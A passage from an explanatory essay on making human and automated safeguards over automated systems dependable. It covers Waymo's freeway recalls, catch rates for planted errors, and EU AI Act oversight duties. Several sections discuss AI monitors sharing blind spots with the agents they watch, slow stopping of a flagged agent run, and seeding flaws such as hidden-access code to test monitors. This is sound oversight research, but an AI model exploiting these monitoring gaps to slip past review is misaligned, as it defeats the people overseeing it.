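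Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is fair, but the software's default of stopping made it worse. A stopped car is usually harmless on an empty side street, but in a live lane it can cause a collision, trap the cars behind it or keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. Smith, a law professor, has pushed for years for a minimum standard for the state a self-driving car may fall back to when it can't continue, and argues that simply pausing in an active lane should not count. Pulling over would be a better default, but it requires the car to keep driving briefly despite the fault or uncertainty that triggered the stop.

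### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on freeways, where they drove on into construction zones they should have avoided. The company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after at least 13 such cases, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports. It had paused freeway rides across the country, and it gradually resumed them from late July.

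Even after the correction, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. In a separate incident, another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesman who called the repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It also issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

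Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. California nevertheless treated the near misses as evidence of a fault that could kill a road worker, and Lion Air should have treated the flight from Denpasar the same way. Waymo's good crash record was not a reason to dismiss this danger, partly because its estimate for human drivers excludes freeways. The restriction is also an example of a limit, since it removes the hazard without waiting for better software. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, but journeys are slower, and some passengers will presumably drive themselves on the freeway instead.

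After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". There is no evidence that this change caused the trouble on the freeways. But the two episodes show that a designer can't simply make a car more or less cautious. The car has to recognise which situation it is in, and construction zones and hand signals vary a great deal.

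### New failures and false stops

Critics of added protection argue that each new device can fail in its own way, as MCAS did. The NRC's process for reactors like the AP1000 addresses this risk with a systematic search for harmful interactions between the passive and active systems. In the main accident analysis, the designer generally gets no credit for the active systems but has to include them in certain cases where they could make an accident worse. Analysts of automated decisions could likewise leave an extra check out of the calculation when it might help and include it when it might do harm.

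False stops are the more common drawback. Suppose the interlock in the earlier example also shuts the plant down needlessly once a year. If there is no other protection, it prevents about one accident a decade, so there are about ten needless stops for each accident prevented. If an operator already stops nine accidents in ten, the interlock prevents only about one a century, and the ratio rises to about 100 to one. Either ratio may be acceptable if an accident would kill people and a stop loses a few hours of production. But restarting a plant carries risks too, and a company that gets tired of false stops may weaken the device, as Uber did with its braking delay.

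The objection is therefore strongest against complicated protection that can take drastic action on its own. It is much weaker against a larger tank, a lower spending limit or a valve that needs no power, because these add few new ways to fail. Designers should try such measures first, and test any interlock as thoroughly for false stops as for missed dangers.

### Where a person is still the best safeguard

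Some faults leave too little time for a person to help. Rajeshkumar gives the example of a process that becomes unsafe within ten seconds and must have automatic protection. But short times don't always rule people out. ONR accepts that a crane driver might react to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes. The driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop. Someone who has watched a screen for hours and must choose among several explanations has none of these advantages.

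A person may also be the best safeguard available when designers can't describe the danger well enough to automate the response. Waymo still tests its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which is reasonable while its software can't reliably recognise a closed lane. In a nuclear accident more severe than the designers planned for, operators have to improvise because no automatic system covers it. ONR warns inspectors to treat claims about operators' early actions in such accidents with "considerable caution", since operators can only have practised them in exercises and limited simulators.

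In these cases people are the best available safeguard, but they can still be unreliable. If the company running a plant can't support its claims about its operators, ONR expects it to change the plant's design or operation so that it no longer needs those claims or can prove more modest ones.

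## Making human intervention more dependable

Anyone who relies on a person to safeguard an automated system needs evidence that the person can do the job, as ONR demands of nuclear plants. The evidence for the usual remedies is uneven. A recent trial supports giving reviewers a second source of information. Planted errors are a good way to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, but it is less clear that they increase it. The case for giving reviewers real authority and regular practice is based mostly on incidents and reasoning.

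*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) relays a useful list of four things an overseer needs to be an effective safeguard: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

### A second source of information

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested one way of giving reviewers more information. The researchers asked 72 physicians with AI training to work through six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

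One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case. The rating was a number with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The score covers all six cases, so it already reflects any good advice that physicians rejected because of the cues. If the cues made no difference where the advice was right, they raised scores in the three cases with flawed advice by about 15 points. In the team's 2025 trial, flawed advice had lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues may have undone roughly half of that kind of damage, though the comparison is loose because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The new trial also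 can't separate the effects of the two cues, since the same physicians saw both. The rating for each case probably accounted for most of the gain, because physicians can't tell from a benchmark score which recommendation to doubt.

The rating helps only if the three models do not share ChatGPT's mistake. When they detect a wrong diagnosis, their average rating is low and the light warns the physician. If all three share the mistake, the light is green and the physician is probably worse off than with no light. Suppose each model misses one wrong recommendation in five. If the models fail independently, all three miss the same error less than 1% of the time (0.2³). But if one error in ten is one that none of them can detect, all three miss at least 10% of errors.

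The trial may have avoided much of this problem because its errors were deliberate, so the three models were not particularly likely to share them. A mistake that ChatGPT makes unprompted may come from something common in medical writing, which the other models have probably also learned from. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that AI monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

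A hospital that wants such a cue should therefore test it first on mistakes its own AI has made. A new blood test or a call to the patient's family is better, because it doesn't depend on any language model. Asking doctors to judge before they see the AI's answer adds no new information, which may be why it didn't help in the experiments that tried it.

### Authority and time to stop the system

Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it. Giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

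Even a company that owns the system can be slow to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began, so nearly 90% of the delay came after someone was already looking. Giving the reviewer permission to pause the run immediately might have helped more than a faster alarm, which would have saved little time.

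Too many alarms can keep people from intervening effectively, just as too little authority can. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 records a week. At that rate, the review would take almost two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but they would have to work a hundred times faster to finish in a week.

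Reviewers may also have too little time on an ordinary day. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline marks. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many errors each approach caught, so they are better evidence about motivation than about accuracy.

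These examples don't prove that giving staff more authority raises the catch rate. But an organisation can easily test whether its staff can stop a system in time by raising an unannounced false alarm and timing how long the system keeps running. If it runs for longer than the harm would take to happen, the staff aren't a safeguard against that harm, however alert they are.

### Practice without the machine

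Some evidence, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, suggests that skills fade when people rely on AI, but there is much less evidence on how to keep them. A sensible approach is to have reviewers decide a random share of cases without the machine's output. This gives them practice and shows how well they would manage if the machine failed.

Nobody can say in advance what share of cases reviewers should handle unaided, but the Polish doctors' occasional unaided work was apparently not enough. An employer should therefore track reviewers' unaided results and increase the practice if those results get worse. If the machine is clearly better than its reviewers, practising on live cases would harm some of the people involved, so old cases with known outcomes are a better choice.

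### Planted errors

Airports have long tested security screeners with software that adds recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real passengers' bags and counts how often screeners report them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, explain that the method also exposes screeners to threats more often and gives them feedback on their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

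In a study at one airport, screeners found 88% of the planted threats, and earlier studies reported rates of about 80% and 90%. These are higher than any of the catch rates from medicine. The tasks differ, though, because a screener looks for a forbidden object and does not have to overrule a machine's advice.

Some of the planted images are recognizable as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% appeared to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray but only 8% for images of bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall ((0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66). So the flaws probably inflate the score, but not by enough to make it worthless.

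The study did not compare screeners who saw planted threats with screeners who saw none, so it can't show that planting threats improves detection. Making threats more frequent probably helps. The benefit of feedback is less certain, since Caruso and colleagues found that people missed rare targets even more often when they learned the result after every image.

A screener can also score well by being too suspicious, since reporting every bag would catch every planted gun. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* therefore covers false alarms as well as hits. Testers should plant harmless cases that look suspicious as well as dangerous ones that look harmless.

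American regulators require a similar test of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. In AI, Apollo Research has planted flaws in records of agents' work to test automated checks at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those checks flag. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change that gives attackers hidden access, and reporting the share that both the checks and the reviewers miss.

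The catch rate a company measures depends on where it plants the flaws. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50 of them. Suppose a company's monitor flags 90% of planted flaws, a filter passes half of those to a person, and the person recognises 80% of what they see. The company catches 36% of the flaws. If it had planted them only among cases already sent to the reviewer, it would have reported 80%.

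Two recent papers suggest ways to refine tests that use planted errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI's scientific judgements, changes one thing in an independently verified answer, then compares results under a neutral instruction and an explicit instruction to audit. With human reviewers, a large gap between the two would suggest that their vigilance depends on expecting a test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a programming agent, separates how carefully people think they checked, what checking they visibly did, and whether they fixed the planted defect, which is the only one of the three that can give a catch rate.

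### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. This oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

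Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse a decision and bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button, and to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

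The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission counts a system as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in its decisions. Organisations therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer.

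None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish detailed standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers.

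Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and does not require anyone to measure that rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, covering such items as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training, or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how many errors they detect. A checklist could approve oversight that doesn't work, while observation is expensive and its results may not carry over to another workplace. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that some teams do even less, pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that it is enough.

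Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law already requires more than a checklist. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and they say a developer that never finds out whether its warnings about automation bias work makes that requirement meaningless. This is the more natural reading of "effectively", but it would be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased, and questions such as fairness in hiring may have no agreed right answer to compare it with. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses.

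The standards could settle much of this. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft's contents page lists a section called "Testing for automation bias" and others on reaction time and overload. A separate standard on quality management became applicable a week after comments closed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Unless the final oversight standard requires a measured result, a company may be able to comply with Article 14 without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

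### After an unplanned rescue

Even with good planned checks, somebody will occasionally stop a failure by doing something unplanned. The organisation usually depends on that person to explain what happened, and they may say little if they expect punishment. Stanislav Petrov's superiors, for example, reprimanded him over his logbook. An employer should judge a deviation by what the person knew and what was at stake, even if it turns out badly. This standard would not excuse recklessness. The employer also should not reward only the overrides that turn out to be right, because that encourages people to gamble.

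Organisations should record the event as a system failure, even if nobody was harmed. The record should include what the machine did wrong, which safeguards failed to stop it, and what information the rescuer had that the machine lacked. Article 26 partly supports this approach. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious enough risk must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities, even if nobody has been injured. But the article doesn't specifically protect the employee who discovered the problem.

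Recording each time a person corrects a system's error can expose a fault that no individual sees. If the call workers in Allegheny County had noted why they went against each misleading score, repeated entries about family histories missing from the score might have led somebody to the faulty database queries.

The organisation can then replace the rescue with a planned safeguard, as Soviet engineers did when they added a satellite with a different view. It should not tell staff to rely less on their judgement until tests show that the safeguard works.

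### Needless overrides

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to counter automation bias may lead people to discount good output. They add that Article 14 may give developers a reason to prefer this mistake, because automation bias is the only bias the law names, and needless overrides harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about, not the developers.

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and a campaign to make reviewers more vigilant raises their catch rate from 50% to 60%. They catch ten more errors. If the campaign also raises the share of right decisions they overrule from 0.5% to 2%, they overrule about 149 more right decisions. The campaign is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a needless override.

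Warnings about particular cases should catch more errors for each piece of sound advice wrongly rejected than general appeals to be sceptical do. The trial by Qazi and colleagues gives some support for this, because its physicians gained overall even though half of the advice was sound. If only one piece of advice in a hundred were wrong, false warnings would matter far more. It also helps if an override only pauses a decision for a second look, because a mistaken doubt then causes a delay rather than a wrong outcome.

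### A decision procedure for designers

In a hypothetical example, a city agency uses a program that compares housing-benefit claims with employers' records and proposes stopping 10,000 payments a year. Independent checks suggest that 5% of the proposals are wrong, so 500 people a year would lose money they are owed. The agency will accept no more than 50 such cases. Its designers could work through the following steps.

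1. Remove the need for a rescue where possible. The agency makes continued payment the default, so nobody loses money because a letter went unanswered. It will overpay some people as a result. A person still has to review each proposed stop, because the program can't tell when an employer's records are out of date.

2. Give the reviewer evidence that the machine lacks. Caseworkers call the claimant and look at recent payslips, instead of reading the program's summary of the same records.

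3. Provide enough time and authority. At half an hour for each proposal, the work takes 5,000 hours a year. If a caseworker has 1,500 hours for it, the agency needs four. Any of them can put a stop on hold, and a supervisor can suspend the whole program.

4. Measure both kinds of error. The agency plants 400 fictitious claims that the program will wrongly propose to stop, and a separate team establishes the right answer for a sample of real ones. Suppose caseworkers catch 280 of the planted errors, or 70%, and overrule 4% of correct proposals. On those figures, 150 people a year would still wrongly lose their benefit, and 380 would keep money they aren't entitled to.

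5. Compare the result with the limit, and change the system if it falls short. The agency could give claimants a month's notice and an easy way to object. If 70% of the 150 objected successfully, 45 errors would remain, just inside the limit. But caseworkers may have been more careful because they suspected a test. If their true catch rate is 60%, then 200 errors get past them and 60 remain after objections. The agency should therefore also bar the program from the types of claim it most often gets wrong.

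6. Treat an unplanned rescue as a report of a fault. Suppose a caseworker recognises the name of a firm that closed last year and, without permission, disconnects its records from the program. The agency doesn't punish her. It looks for other claims that relied on those records, tells the supplier, and adds an automatic check for employers that have stopped sending data. It gives itself no credit for the chance that a caseworker will recognise the next firm.
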